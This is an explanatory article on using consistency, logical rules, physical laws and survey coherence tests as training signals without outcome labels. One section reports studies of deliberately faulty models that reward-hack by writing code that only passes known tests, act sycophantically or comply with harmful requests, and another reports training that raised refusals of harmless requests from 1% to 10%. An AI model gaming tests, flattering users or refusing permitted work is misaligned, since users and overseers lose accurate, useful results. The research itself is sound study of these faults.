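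The logical term penalises this solution, but not necessarily enough. With α = 50, the researchers' starting value, and each contradictory pair counted in both orders, the constant labels in this example still score higher than the accurate ones, at about −150 against −527. The researchers found that maximising U left many contradictions in practice, so they also repair the labels directly. The search begins with eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time. Whenever two labels conflict, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score. It accepts any change that raises U and, mainly early on, some that lower it, which helps it escape poor starting points.

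How much the logical rules help depends on the task. Without them, the search nearly always gave every example the same label when it compared replies to users' requests, but rarely did so when it judged factual claims. For factual claims and maths solutions, the rule against accepting two different answers prevents the search from labelling every answer "true", but still allows it to label every answer "false". The researchers credit most of their success to mutual predictability.

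They used the finished labels to train Llama models, then measured accuracy on separate test sets:

| Task | Trained on human or reference labels | Internal Coherence Maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this factual claim true? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

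The method was also about 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, while human annotators were 60% accurate. In a larger test, the researchers used it to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them and used that to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

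The method can only label by categories that the model already treats as natural. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and used the method to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, since nothing in the task indicated that preference. They also could not rule out that the Llama models had seen some of the benchmark answers during their original training, although this is unlikely to explain the result with the Claude assistant, which used production data.

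The last column of the table shows contrast-consistent search, an older method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method does not determine which of its two outputs means "true", so the figures in the table use whichever assignment was more accurate, which overstates its performance. Its main weakness, which Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023, is that any division of questions into yes and no can satisfy its training objective.

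Mutual predictability rules out many of these arbitrary divisions, because a model cannot predict a random label from other random labels. False labels can still score well if they follow something prominent in the prompts. If every prompt included the opinion of Farquhar and colleagues' character Alice, labels that recorded her opinion would be easy to predict from one another and would break no logical rule. The same is true of labels that record what a human evaluator would believe. The good results in the table came from subjects where the model's most natural way of sorting the statements was close to the truth.

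### Training misaligned models to agree with themselves

A model can be consistent in bad behaviour as well as in wrong answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on bad examples to create 108 models with deliberate faults. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs and measured whether each fault became more or less common.

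Five of the methods have the model write its own training examples, and the other two train it to react the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. One of the five keeps the reply in which the model was most confident, and another keeps replies that agree when the model answers in different formats.

| Fault | What the faulty model does | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
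| Emergent misalignment | Gives harmful answers on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad advice, such as risky financial tips | 72% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | Judges restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue, such as a mention of "ambiance" | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Confirms a user's wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 | 25% |

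The two methods that use misleading cues had the largest effects. On average they reduced reward hacking by 55 and 49 percentage points, but they increased sycophancy by 19 and 10. Earlier studies had reduced sycophancy with the same methods. Africa and Mani explain that those studies began with ordinary models, whose replies to the neutral prompts were usually sound. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the replies used as training targets were often sycophantic too.

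Consistency training hardly changed sycophancy in models that had already received instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Among Llama 3.1 models, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the raw versions and lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned ones. Most people use instruction-tuned models, but some developers apply consistency training before that stage.

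To find out how much of this was due to consistency, the researchers ran a control in which each model wrote one reply per prompt and trained on it, without comparing or selecting replies. Reward hacking decreased in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, much as before, so much of the improvement seems to come from retraining a model on its own output rather than from agreement. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points in the control, but rose by 4.2 points when the most confident reply was chosen and by 7.8 when the model revised its own draft. It also rose when a separate reward model selected the replies, so the problem is not limited to models that judge themselves.

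Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how consistent a model's fault is. Their reward-hacking models misbehaved in many different ways, so training towards a common reply tended to remove the fault. The sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, which training reinforced. When they compared the training replies of a small and a large model to the same prompts, the replies differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This support is indirect, because it measures differences between two models rather than variation within one. They say that a full causal explanation is still missing. They did not test models that deceive people in pursuit of a goal, but they expect those models to behave consistently too.

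Reducing one fault can also hide an increase in another. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, scored from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, including many in which the original fault had become less common.

### Changing the rule or the behaviour

When two answers conflict, as with the forecasts for 2040 and 2060, training can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *Self-CTRL*, where the conflict is between how a model describes its behavior and how it behaves. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, and it replied that it would refuse them, but in a separate conversation it agreed to write an argument for ignoring non-Western thinkers.

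During training, the model states a rule in one context and responds to a request in another, and a panel of AI judges scores whether the response follows the rule. The researchers can reward rules that fit a fixed response, responses that fit a fixed rule, or both. The first two methods both raise the consistency score, but they produce very different models.

Changing the model's behaviour cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Changing its stated rules instead improved safety less but made the model easier to predict. The researchers measured how much the rules helped another AI model predict refusals, as a share of the possible improvement. For example, if the rules raise accuracy from 60% to 90%, they provide 75% of the possible improvement. A negative figure means that the rules made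 predictions worse. The figure was −9% before training, and it rose to 81% when training changed the rules but fell to −29% when training changed the behaviour. When training changed both, the figure was 66%, and 3.5% of harmful requests succeeded.

A model could also satisfy the judges by refusing every request and saying that it does so. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for unnecessary refusals and mixed in ordinary instruction training. In early attempts, models often ended up with only the rule "be safe", which fits almost any response because the model can decide what counts as safe. The researchers then required rules to state what the model will refuse, what it will provide and under what conditions. Even then, the training requests have to include some that the model refuses, because if it complies with all of them, a vague rule earns the same reward as a precise one.

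An experiment with simulated coins shows when it makes sense to change the explanation. Pres and colleagues trained a model to produce sequences of flips for 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads, and told it the probability for only half of them. The model learned to imitate the other coins, but its estimates of their probabilities were worse than giving the average for every coin. For 40 of these coins, the researchers then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that matched its own flips. Its stated probabilities became much more accurate, explaining 60% of the variation in the true values, and they also improved for ten coins that this training had not used.

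This worked because the model had learned the flips from real examples, so the flips contained information that its explanations lacked. Rewarding the model for flips that matched its stated probabilities could have made the two just as consistent, but only by making the flips wrong in the same way as the explanations.

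## Do physical laws and symmetries work as training signals in scientific models?

Physical laws can provide a much stronger training signal than the laws of probability. The law of gravity fixes how quickly a dropped ball speeds up, whereas the laws of probability allow any forecast from 0 to 100% for a single event. Researchers have trained models on physical laws with few or no outcome labels. They can usually check the results afterwards against measurements or a conventional simulation, so they can tell when a model has obeyed the law but still given the wrong answer.

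### Training a network on an equation

A physics-informed neural network learns to solve a differential equation, which is a rule for how a quantity changes. The network takes a time, and a position if the quantity also varies in space, and outputs the quantity's value. Its training loss has two parts. The first is the equation residual, which is the amount by which the outputs break the equation at sample points called collocation points. The second is the error at points where the value is already known, usually the start of the simulation (the initial condition) and the edges of the region (the boundary conditions).

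Suppose u is the share of a pond that algae cover, and it grows according to du/dt = u(1 − u). With N collocation points tᵢ and a known starting share u₀, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [u′(tᵢ) − u(tᵢ)(1 − u(tᵢ))]² + [u(0) − u₀]².

The first term is a violation score and the second is an anchor. If the algae cover 1% of the pond at the start, the correct curve is u = 1/(1 + 99e⁻ᵗ), which reaches 50% at about t = 4.6 and 99% at about t = 9.2.

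The constant functions u = 0 and u = 1 also have zero residual, because they never change and u(1 − u) is zero for both. Only the initial condition rules them out, and it can do so very weakly. A network with a constant output of 0.01 meets the initial condition exactly, and its residual term is (0.01 × 0.99)², or about 0.0001. A constant output of 0.005 has a lower total loss, about 0.00005. Both outputs are wrong by about 99 percentage points at t = 10, yet a rough approximation of the correct curve could easily have a higher loss.

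A fixed point is a state in which a system does not change. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the system moves away. In the pond, full cover is stable and zero cover is unstable, since even a few algae will spread. The residual is zero at both, so it does not show which one is stable.

### Networks that settle on a constant

Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the motion of a weight on a spring. With 68 randomly placed collocation points, it learned the oscillation accurately. With 32, its prediction usually followed the correct curve for a while, then dropped to zero and stayed there. The switch happened in a wide gap between two collocation points, where breaking the equation carried no penalty. After the gap, the prediction of zero satisfied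 the equation perfectly, because a motionless weight is also a solution.

Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (*On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems*, 2022) tested a frictionless pendulum, which has a stable fixed point when it hangs straight down (0°) and an unstable one when it balances upright (180°). They trained 100 networks in each setting and counted a run as successful if its relative error was below 15%. The table gives the success rates for a small and a large network of the same type.

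| Starting angle | Small, 2.5 s | Small, 5 s | Small, 7.5 s | Large, 2.5 s | Large, 5 s | Large, 7.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 98% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| 100° | 100% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| 175° | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 92% | 1% |

The failed runs ended near one of the two fixed points. Failure was more common in long simulations and when the pendulum started close to a fixed point. A larger network helped, but not enough for a long simulation that started almost upright.

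In some cases the wrong answer also had the better violation score. Rohrhofer and colleagues studied an equation much like the one for the pond, y′ = y(1 − y²), and built the exact initial value into the network. Control networks, which also received ten correct values only during the first half of training, found the correct curve. When the initial value was very close to zero, networks without those ten values wrongly stayed near zero, yet reached a lower residual than the control networks.

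The same thing happened with fluid flowing past a round obstacle, which should produce a regular series of vortices. One network received data for half of the first cycle and had to continue the simulation from the equations. It settled into a steady flow with no vortices, and its lowest residual loss was 0.000083. A network that had data for all three cycles reproduced the vortices, but its loss was 0.000207. An overseer who chose between them by violation score would have chosen the wrong one. The exact solution has a loss of zero, but a network only approximates it, and a steady flow is easier to approximate than an oscillating one.

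Researchers disagree about why training gets stuck. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) argues that the networks stop early on the way to the true solution because they calculate with too few digits. In one of Rohrhofer and colleagues' examples, which fits this explanation, a network that was still stuck after 50,000 rounds of training escaped when they trained it for 200,000. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) found that networks still fail with more precise arithmetic when there are too few collocation points, and concludes that they fit those points at the expense of everything between them. Both explanations may apply in different cases, and they suggest different remedies (more digits or more points).

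### Remedies that add no outcome labels

Leiteritz and Pflüger reduced the failures by penalising sudden rises in the residual, which tended to occur where the prediction switched to zero, and by spacing the collocation points evenly to avoid wide gaps. With both changes, 12 points were enough. They also compared even and random placement over 30 runs for each number of points. With about 20 points, nearly all the evenly spaced runs succeeded and most of the random ones failed. They expect even spacing to work less well in problems with many dimensions, where a regular grid needs far more points.

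Shortening the simulated time span also helps. As Rohrhofer and colleagues reduced it, the false solution gradually stopped being a place where training could get stuck. A developer can therefore solve a long problem in short stages, using the end of each stage as the initial condition for the next.

Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, use the equation itself to tell stable from unstable fixed points. For the pond, a small disturbance grows at the rate 1 − 2u, the derivative of u(1 − u). This is +1 when u = 0 and −1 when u = 1. Their penalty at each collocation point is

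max(1 − 2u, 0) × exp(−u′²/0.01).

The second factor is close to 1 only when the output is hardly changing. A network that always outputs 0 therefore receives a penalty of 1, while one that always outputs 1 receives none. The correct curve also receives a penalty while it is still near zero, but the penalty's weight falls to zero halfway through training.

They ran ten networks in each setting, choosing settings in which ordinary training performs poorly. For y′ = y − y³, the same equation as Rohrhofer and colleagues' y′ = y(1 − y²), the penalty raised the success rate from 10% or less to 100% in all 25 settings. For the longest simulations of a damped oscillator, it raised the rate from 0% to between 40% and 70%. In some settings of a predator–prey model, every run still failed. The penalty also assumes that the correct answer does not stay at an unstable fixed point, which is usually true,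 but a pond that starts with no algae stays at zero even when that fixed point is unstable.

Another failure can occur when the network influences how its own errors are measured. Some methods multiply the residual by a set of test functions and require the average of each product to be zero, rather than requiring a zero residual at every point. Suppose the correct answer is a single arch of a sine wave, sin(πx), and the network can adjust both the height and the frequency of its own wave. If the method also uses a wave of that adjustable frequency as the test function, training can set the height to zero and the frequency to two. The average of sin(πx) × sin(2πx) from 0 to 1 is zero, so the network passes the test even though its output is zero everywhere. *Physics-informed solution reconstruction in elasticity and heat transfer* (2025) describes an infinite family of these solutions and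 avoids them by keeping the test functions fixed. Better optimisation alone is not enough to prevent trivial solutions. *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025) found that Newton's method, a powerful way of solving equations, also converged to one when the training objective came from physics.

### Tracking objects without labels

In *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, Stewart and Ermon (2016) trained small networks to find objects in video without position labels. For free fall, they filmed 65 throws of an object, such as a pillow. The network took one frame at a time and output a height. The loss measured how far five consecutive heights were from the nearest parabola with the curvature that gravity produces.

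A network that outputs the same height for every frame fails this test, because at ten frames a second, the downward movement of a falling object increases by about 10 cm from each interval to the next. On new images, the heights from the network trained with the law had a correlation of 90.1% with heights measured by hand, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on labels. The law left only the zero level for height undecided.

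They then tried to track a man walking at a steady speed. Steady motion requires the position to change by the same amount in every interval, and a change of zero satisfies this. If the outputs y fit the constraint, so do λy + C for any numbers λ and C, including λ = 0. Without extra terms, the network always converged to a constant output.

Stewart and Ermon therefore added a reward for outputs that varied across the frames. That reward alone would have pushed the outputs towards infinity, so they also penalised outputs outside the range 0 to 10. The network's positions then had a correlation of 95.4% with the man's measured positions. A network trained on labels reached 80.5%, which they attribute to overfitting on a training set of only 11 recordings. However, they fitted the scale and zero point separately for each recording before calculating these correlations, so the result does not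 show that an output of 5 meant the same position in every scene.

The added terms contain no information about where the man was. They worked because the network processed each frame separately, so it could not produce steady change by counting frames and had to track something in the picture that moved steadily. In these recordings that was the man, but a cloud drifting across the background would also have satisfied the loss.

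A third experiment used a logical implication instead of a law of motion. The images contained video game characters, and Mario appeared in every image that contained Peach. Two networks learned to detect them from the rule that "Peach is present" implies "Mario is present". Always answering yes to both satisfies the rule, so the researchers added three terms to the training objective, which encouraged varied answers and the same answer for mirrored images. Training failed without any one of the three. Even with all three, the second network could still satisfy the objective by reporting Mario when both characters were present or both were absent. The researchers excluded this false solution by making each network rely on one small region of the image. The networks then described the 128 test images correctly, but the researchers had to find and block each false solution themselves.

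### Newtonian rewards for generated video

Programs that generate video often show objects that float or change speed for no reason. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, tried to correct this with a reward for constant acceleration. They used videos of objects falling, being thrown, and sliding up or down ramps. A separate model estimated the velocity v in each frame from how the picture changed, and training minimised

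‖vₜ₊₁ − 2vₜ + vₜ₋₁‖².

This loss is zero when the velocity changes by the same amount from each frame to the next. Stewart and Ermon's free-fall loss specified the size of the acceleration, but this one allows any constant acceleration, including zero. When Le and colleagues used it alone, the generator learned to make objects disappear, because an empty scene has no motion to penalise.

To prevent this, they added a reward they call mass conservation. It compares visual features of each generated frame with those of the matching frame in a simulated video, and does not measure mass. The simulated video is a correct answer, so this reward works much like an outcome label.

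| Training | Acceleration error | Velocity error | Overlap with the correct object area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either reward | 3.32 | 0.279 | 0.110 |
| Constant acceleration only | 2.53 | 0.274 | 0.117 |
| Similarity to the simulation only | 3.33 | 0.279 | 0.115 |
| Both | 3.04 | 0.263 | 0.127 |

The version that made objects vanish had the lowest acceleration error, the measure closest to the reward, so anyone who judged by that measure would have preferred it. The combined version was better on the other two measures. It also reduced acceleration error by 16% on unfamiliar videos, such as those with faster motion and steeper ramps.

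Both rewards were necessary, but the second depends on a simulation that already gives the correct motion. A developer could instead check that the object is still in the picture, which needs no simulation, but a motionless object would pass that check.

### Conservation in climate models

A climate emulator is a neural network that imitates a slower physical simulation. These networks usually learn from many simulated examples, so conservation laws supplement labels rather than replace them. Developers can penalise violations or enforce the laws exactly.

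*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) compared penalizing violations of conservation laws with enforcing the laws exactly, in a network that predicts how clouds and rising air redistribute heat and water. Correct answers must conserve energy, water and two kinds of radiation. In the exact version, the network predicted 214 outputs and fixed layers calculated the remaining four from the conservation laws. Both methods slightly raised the mean squared error, from 149 without constraints to 151 with a small penalty and 152 with exact enforcement. The penalty reduced the average violation by a factor of 2.4, while exact enforcement removed it apart from rounding errors.

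This is possible because errors can cancel. Suppose 10 units of water enter a column of air, 7 fall as rain and 3 stay in the air. A prediction of 4 units of rain and 6 staying also adds up to 10, although each part is wrong by 3. If e₁ and e₂ are the two errors, the squared violation is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂ = 9 + 9 − 18 = 0.

Beucler and colleagues found that the constraints made some totals more accurate, such as the combined effect on heat and moisture in a column, but not necessarily their separate parts. The exact method also produced larger errors in the outputs it calculated from the others. They reduced these errors by giving those outputs more weight in training. They warn that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions in a climate warmer than that of the training data.

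Without any constraint, small violations of physical laws can build up. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) describes a model that does not enforce conservation. Over one simulated day, its total dry-air mass grew by 0.51% and its total energy by 0.76%. In the physical model used for comparison, these totals changed by 0.01% or less.

Many recent emulators therefore include a corrector, a program that adjusts each prediction to satisfy the law. *CAMulator* (2025), for example, compares the total dry-air mass with its starting value and changes the surface pressure to remove the difference. *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes* (Sha, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) presents similar correctors for moisture and energy.

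*Evaluating Predictor-Corrector Dependence in Hard-Constrained Climate Emulators* (2026) tested a corrector on the emulator ACE2 and found that it worked as designed. The largest drift in dry-air pressure averaged 0.0625 pascals with the corrector and 1,332 pascals (about 1.3% of normal surface pressure) without it. Without the corrector, 33.1% of precipitation values were negative, which is impossible. But in a longer test, precipitation error was 2.46% higher with the corrector over 10 days and 1.75% higher over 30.

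A corrector can also hide a failing model. *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (2026) describes an emulator that researchers continued training with a corrector for the water budget. The corrected output balanced perfectly throughout, but the network's own precipitation predictions became much too low. The standard conservation check missed this because it covered only the corrected output. The researchers compared this with a version that also trained the uncorrected predictions against data and penalised their imbalance. For the same reason, an overseer can record the violation score before any repair.

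A conservation law may also leave open which prediction to change, as with the forecasts for 2040 and 2060. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) studied how rain and evaporation would initially respond if atmospheric carbon dioxide quadrupled. An emulator can balance its water budget by rescaling either the rain or the evaporation. Both methods conserved water, but neither was enough to produce the correct response, and rescaling the evaporation gave a response in the wrong direction.

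### Conserving energy on the wrong trajectory

Energy conservation allows many motions that never happen. A pendulum released from rest at 25° should swing, but a simulation in which it stays at 25° conserves energy perfectly, because neither its height nor its speed changes.

*The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) examines neural networks that predict forces in simulations of molecules. These simulations calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms a tiny step and repeat. A network can predict the energy of each arrangement of atoms and derive the forces from how that energy changes as the atoms move. Such forces are conservative, meaning that they cannot create energy from nothing. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster but does not guarantee that they conserve energy.

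In simulations of liquid water with no temperature control, a model that predicted forces directly heated the water by about 7 degrees every trillionth of a second. A general-purpose model called ORB heated it about ten times faster. Yet on a scale from 0 for perfectly conservative forces to 1 for forces with no conservative part, the two models scored only 0.004 and 0.015. A violation that seems negligible in one prediction can therefore matter a great deal when each prediction feeds into the next.

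The simplest repair is to rescale all the atoms' speeds after each step to keep the total energy constant. This stopped the runaway heating and conserved energy exactly, but the energy was still distributed wrongly among the atoms. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms settled at very different temperatures, whereas in real water at equilibrium they have the same temperature.

Controlling the average temperature in a similar way had the same weakness. With a target of 300 kelvin (27 °C), ORB's water averaged 301 kelvin, but its hydrogen averaged 336 kelvin and its oxygen 230 kelvin (about −43 °C). The two errors nearly cancelled because water has two hydrogen atoms for each oxygen atom. Adjusting each atom separately kept the temperatures close to the target, but it slowed the atoms' movement through the liquid by a factor of up to five.

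Deriving the forces from an energy prevents the heating but does not guarantee the right motion. If a network learns an energy that makes a spring twice as stiff as it really is, a weight on that spring will conserve the learned energy but oscillate about 41% too fast. The network still needs accurate examples to learn the right energy.

Bigi and colleagues considered a training penalty for non-conservative forces, but computing it exactly can require three evaluations per atom, or 576 for one arrangement of 64 water molecules. They recommend training one network to predict both direct and conservative forces. The simulation uses the fast direct forces for most steps and corrects them with conservative forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the simulation took only about 20% longer than one using direct forces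 alone.

### Three ways to teach a symmetry

A developer can build a symmetry into a network, train on transformed copies of the data (data augmentation), or penalise violations of the symmetry. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues compared the first two methods in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), using simulated collisions between solid objects. Rotating, shifting or mirroring the whole scene changes the correct prediction in the same way. The researchers trained an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and a similar network with this symmetry built in.

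With plenty of data, the network with built-in symmetry had about half the error of the ordinary one at every training budget tested. Its advantage was much larger when data was scarce, but augmentation closed the gap if the ordinary network trained on the same data thousands of times. When each network saw every example only once, augmentation made no difference.

These results come from one task and two types of network. The researchers measured training budgets by counting calculations, but two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time. Their largest budget was about a millionth of the budget for the largest language models at the time. Some prominent scientific models, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, use augmentation instead of built-in symmetry.

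Penalties appear less dependable, though the evidence is thinner. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) studied networks that outline objects in images. If one object grows, its outline should grow to match. Training on resized objects helped but did not make the networks reliably consistent, and adding a penalty for violations did not solve the problem.

A penalty can also have its own degenerate answer. If the score is the gap between two outputs, a network can halve it by halving all its outputs. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) avoids this with a relative score. For one layer of a network, with weights W, an input x and a transformation g, the score is

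‖W(gx) − g(Wx)‖ / (‖W‖ ‖x‖).

Halving the weights halves both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so the score stays the same.

A symmetry does not determine the answer, however a network learns it. In the collision task, a network that predicts that nothing will move satisfies the symmetry perfectly. Brehmer and colleagues' networks learned what happens in a collision from simulated examples, and the symmetry helped them do so with less data or computing.

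The best method also depends on the constraint. Bigi and colleagues note that molecular models can learn rotational symmetry well from rotated copies of the data. Models cannot learn energy conservation this way, because that law concerns how the forces change as the atoms move and there is no transformed copy to train on.

### When the system lacks the symmetry

A false constraint can prevent a model from learning the right answer. Collisions on Earth have full rotational symmetry only if the direction of gravity rotates with the objects, so Brehmer and colleagues treated that direction as part of the scene.

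Suppose a developer builds rotational symmetry into a model but leaves gravity out. The model has to predict how far a round ball will move in the second after someone lets go of it. Rotating the ball about its centre changes nothing, so the predicted movement d must satisfy Rd = d for every rotation R, which is true only if d = 0. The model therefore predicts that the ball will hover, however many falling balls are in its training data. This prediction has a violation score of zero, even though the ball should fall about 4.9 metres.

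Augmenting the data with rotated copies leads to the same mistake. In the copies, identical balls fall in every direction, so the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of those motions, which is no movement.

A penalty allows a compromise between the constraint and the data. For a predicted fall of d metres, the average squared violation over all rotations is 2d². If the penalty has weight λ, training minimises (d − 4.9)² + 2λd², which gives d = 4.9/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 0.5, the model predicts a fall of 2.45 metres, half the correct 4.9 metres. However long training continues, the violation score stays well above zero, which may alert the developer that the constraint conflicts with the data, a warning that exact enforcement does not give.

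In practice, the harm from a mistaken symmetry may be smaller and harder to notice. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) studied a method that learns to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. Building in the assumption that scale does not matter helped the method generalise to new kinds of problem but made it somewhat worse on the kind it had trained on. The researchers suspect that scale was informative in the training problems, and that relying on it hurt performance when the problems changed.

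Conservation laws can also conflict with the data. *WIND* (2026) keeps the total dry-air mass exactly constant in a four-year weather simulation, whereas the same model without the constraint drifts after about 200 days. But this total rises and falls slightly with the seasons in the historical reference dataset, so a model that holds it constant cannot match that dataset exactly.

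## Can structural constraints test policy analysis?

Researchers can usually check a physical simulation against measurements, but a policy analyst often has nothing to measure, since nobody sees the effects of a rejected policy. Even when a government adopts a policy, the value of the result may stay unknown. A clean river basin, for example, has no market price.

Economists have tried for decades to measure such values with contingent valuation, surveys that ask people what they would pay for something that has no market. They cannot compare the answers with true values, so they check whether the answers are consistent with each other. These checks are one of the longest trials of structural constraints on answers without outcome labels, and the disputes over them are now relevant to language models that give policy advice.

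### The scope test

A scope test compares what people would pay for different amounts of the same good. If people want the good, they should value a larger amount at least as much as a smaller one.

The best-known scope test followed the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to use contingent valuation to estimate the damage, so it hired researchers to examine the method. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people at two shopping malls near Atlanta what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil so that migrating waterfowl could not land in them. They told one group that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, another group 20,000 and a third 200,000.

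| Birds saved each year | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, people offered no more to reduce the harm from all oil spills than from small spills alone. The researchers concluded that contingent valuation was not accurate enough for deciding what a company should pay for this kind of damage.

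However, the bird survey hardly breaks the scope constraint as stated. The only drop is $2, and someone who offers $25 for everything satisfies the constraint. Counting the result as a failure requires assuming that 200,000 birds should be worth noticeably more than 2,000. Most people would accept that, but it goes beyond the constraint. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that economic theory predicts the direction of the difference but not its size. Theory even allows the extra birds to be worth nothing.

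Carson also argues that people may have valued something other than what the researchers meant to ask about. The questionnaires described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who focused on the percentages could reasonably treat the first two as the same. When Carson removed extreme answers and used the percentages instead of the numbers of birds, offers rose by about $8.50 for each percentage point. Even so, Carson counts the study as evidence that people were insensitive to scope.

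A similar misunderstanding can arise when one action has several effects. Suppose researchers ask one group how much they would pay to buy a habitat to protect five endangered species, and ask another group how much they would pay to buy the same habitat to protect two of them. The second group may realise that the purchase would protect all five. Equal offers would then be correct, because both groups would be paying for the same thing.

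In 1993, a panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, asked for "adequate" responsiveness to scope, which left room for dispute about how much was enough. Whitehead (2024) reports in *They doth protest too much, methinks* that Arrow and colleagues later preferred "plausible" and wanted researchers to consider the size of the difference as well as its statistical significance.

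Whitehead measures this with scope elasticity, the percentage by which value rises when the amount rises by 1%. In the bird study, a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by 10%, an elasticity of about 0.02. One book critical of contingent valuation uses 0.20 as the lowest plausible figure. By that standard, if 2,000 birds are worth $80, 200,000 should be worth at least $80 × 100^0.2, or about $201. Whitehead calls the cut-off questionable. It would rule out someone who offers $25 for everything, but also someone who sincerely cares that the ponds are safe and not how many birds they would otherwise kill.

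### The adding-up test

An adding-up test can catch identical offers without a cut-off. Someone who would pay $25 to clean one lake, $25 to clean another once the first is clean, and $25 to clean both has given answers that don't add up. The rule is

value of A and B = value of A + value of B once A is in place and paid for.

The second term matters because people often value the second of two similar things less. Suppose a family would pay $60 for one clean lake nearby and another $30 for a second, so both together are worth $90 to them. If researchers ask a different group about each lake, as though it were the only one on offer, the two answers add up to $120, even though nobody has made a mistake. Paying for the first lake also leaves the family with less money for the second (an income effect).

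Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, divided a set of water improvements into four parts. Respondents' values for the parts added up to about three times the value for the whole. The researchers concluded that either the respondents had not answered truthfully or their real preferences did not fit standard economic theory.

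Whitehead (2017) offers another explanation in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test"*. A valid test has to tell people that they already have the earlier parts and have paid for them. Whitehead argues that the survey never explained this, so the parts should have added up to more than the whole. The four parts came to $610 and the whole to $201. These are small sums for most households, so the income effect alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The effect of already having similar improvements could be much larger, but the survey did not measure it.

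The data were also poor. Each person said yes or no to a single price, and support should fall as the price rises. But for the whole set of improvements, 61% said yes at $45 and 69% at $80. All five versions of the survey had at least one such reversal. These reversals may be due to small samples, but they make the estimates imprecise.

Whitehead first reported that the data passed the adding-up test under some other estimation methods, but in 2024 he admitted a statistical error in a published version of that argument. His corrected calculation put the value of the whole between $234 and $2,062. That range includes his estimate of $1,114 for the sum of the parts, so he still concludes that the data do not show a violation. But with a range this wide, the test would miss most violations, so better data are needed to show whether the answers add up.

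The OECD notes that contingent valuation surveys are still widely used for policy, though they remain controversial after thousands of studies.

### Language models as policy advisers

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six language models a survey of this kind, taken from an earlier study of households in three American river basins. Each model had to advise a family of four whether to vote for cleaner water in return for a yearly tax for five years. The researchers varied the tax from $20 to $3,000, as well as the family's income, the size of the improvement and the area it covered. They collected 16,200 votes.

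They asked the models to act as advisers because this makes a violation easier to interpret. A member of the public who offers to pay less for a policy that delivers everything another does, and more, may have been confused by a difficult question, but an adviser who recommends doing so has made an error.

| What changes | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher tax | Fewer votes in favour | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini mostly ignored the tax |
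| Larger improvement | Value does not fall | One violation, small enough to be chance |
| A distant river area instead of the family's own | Value falls | Held in all 33 comparisons scored |
| The whole region instead of the family's own area within it | Value does not fall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed all of theirs |
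| Higher income | Value does not fall | Held in all 69 comparisons scored |

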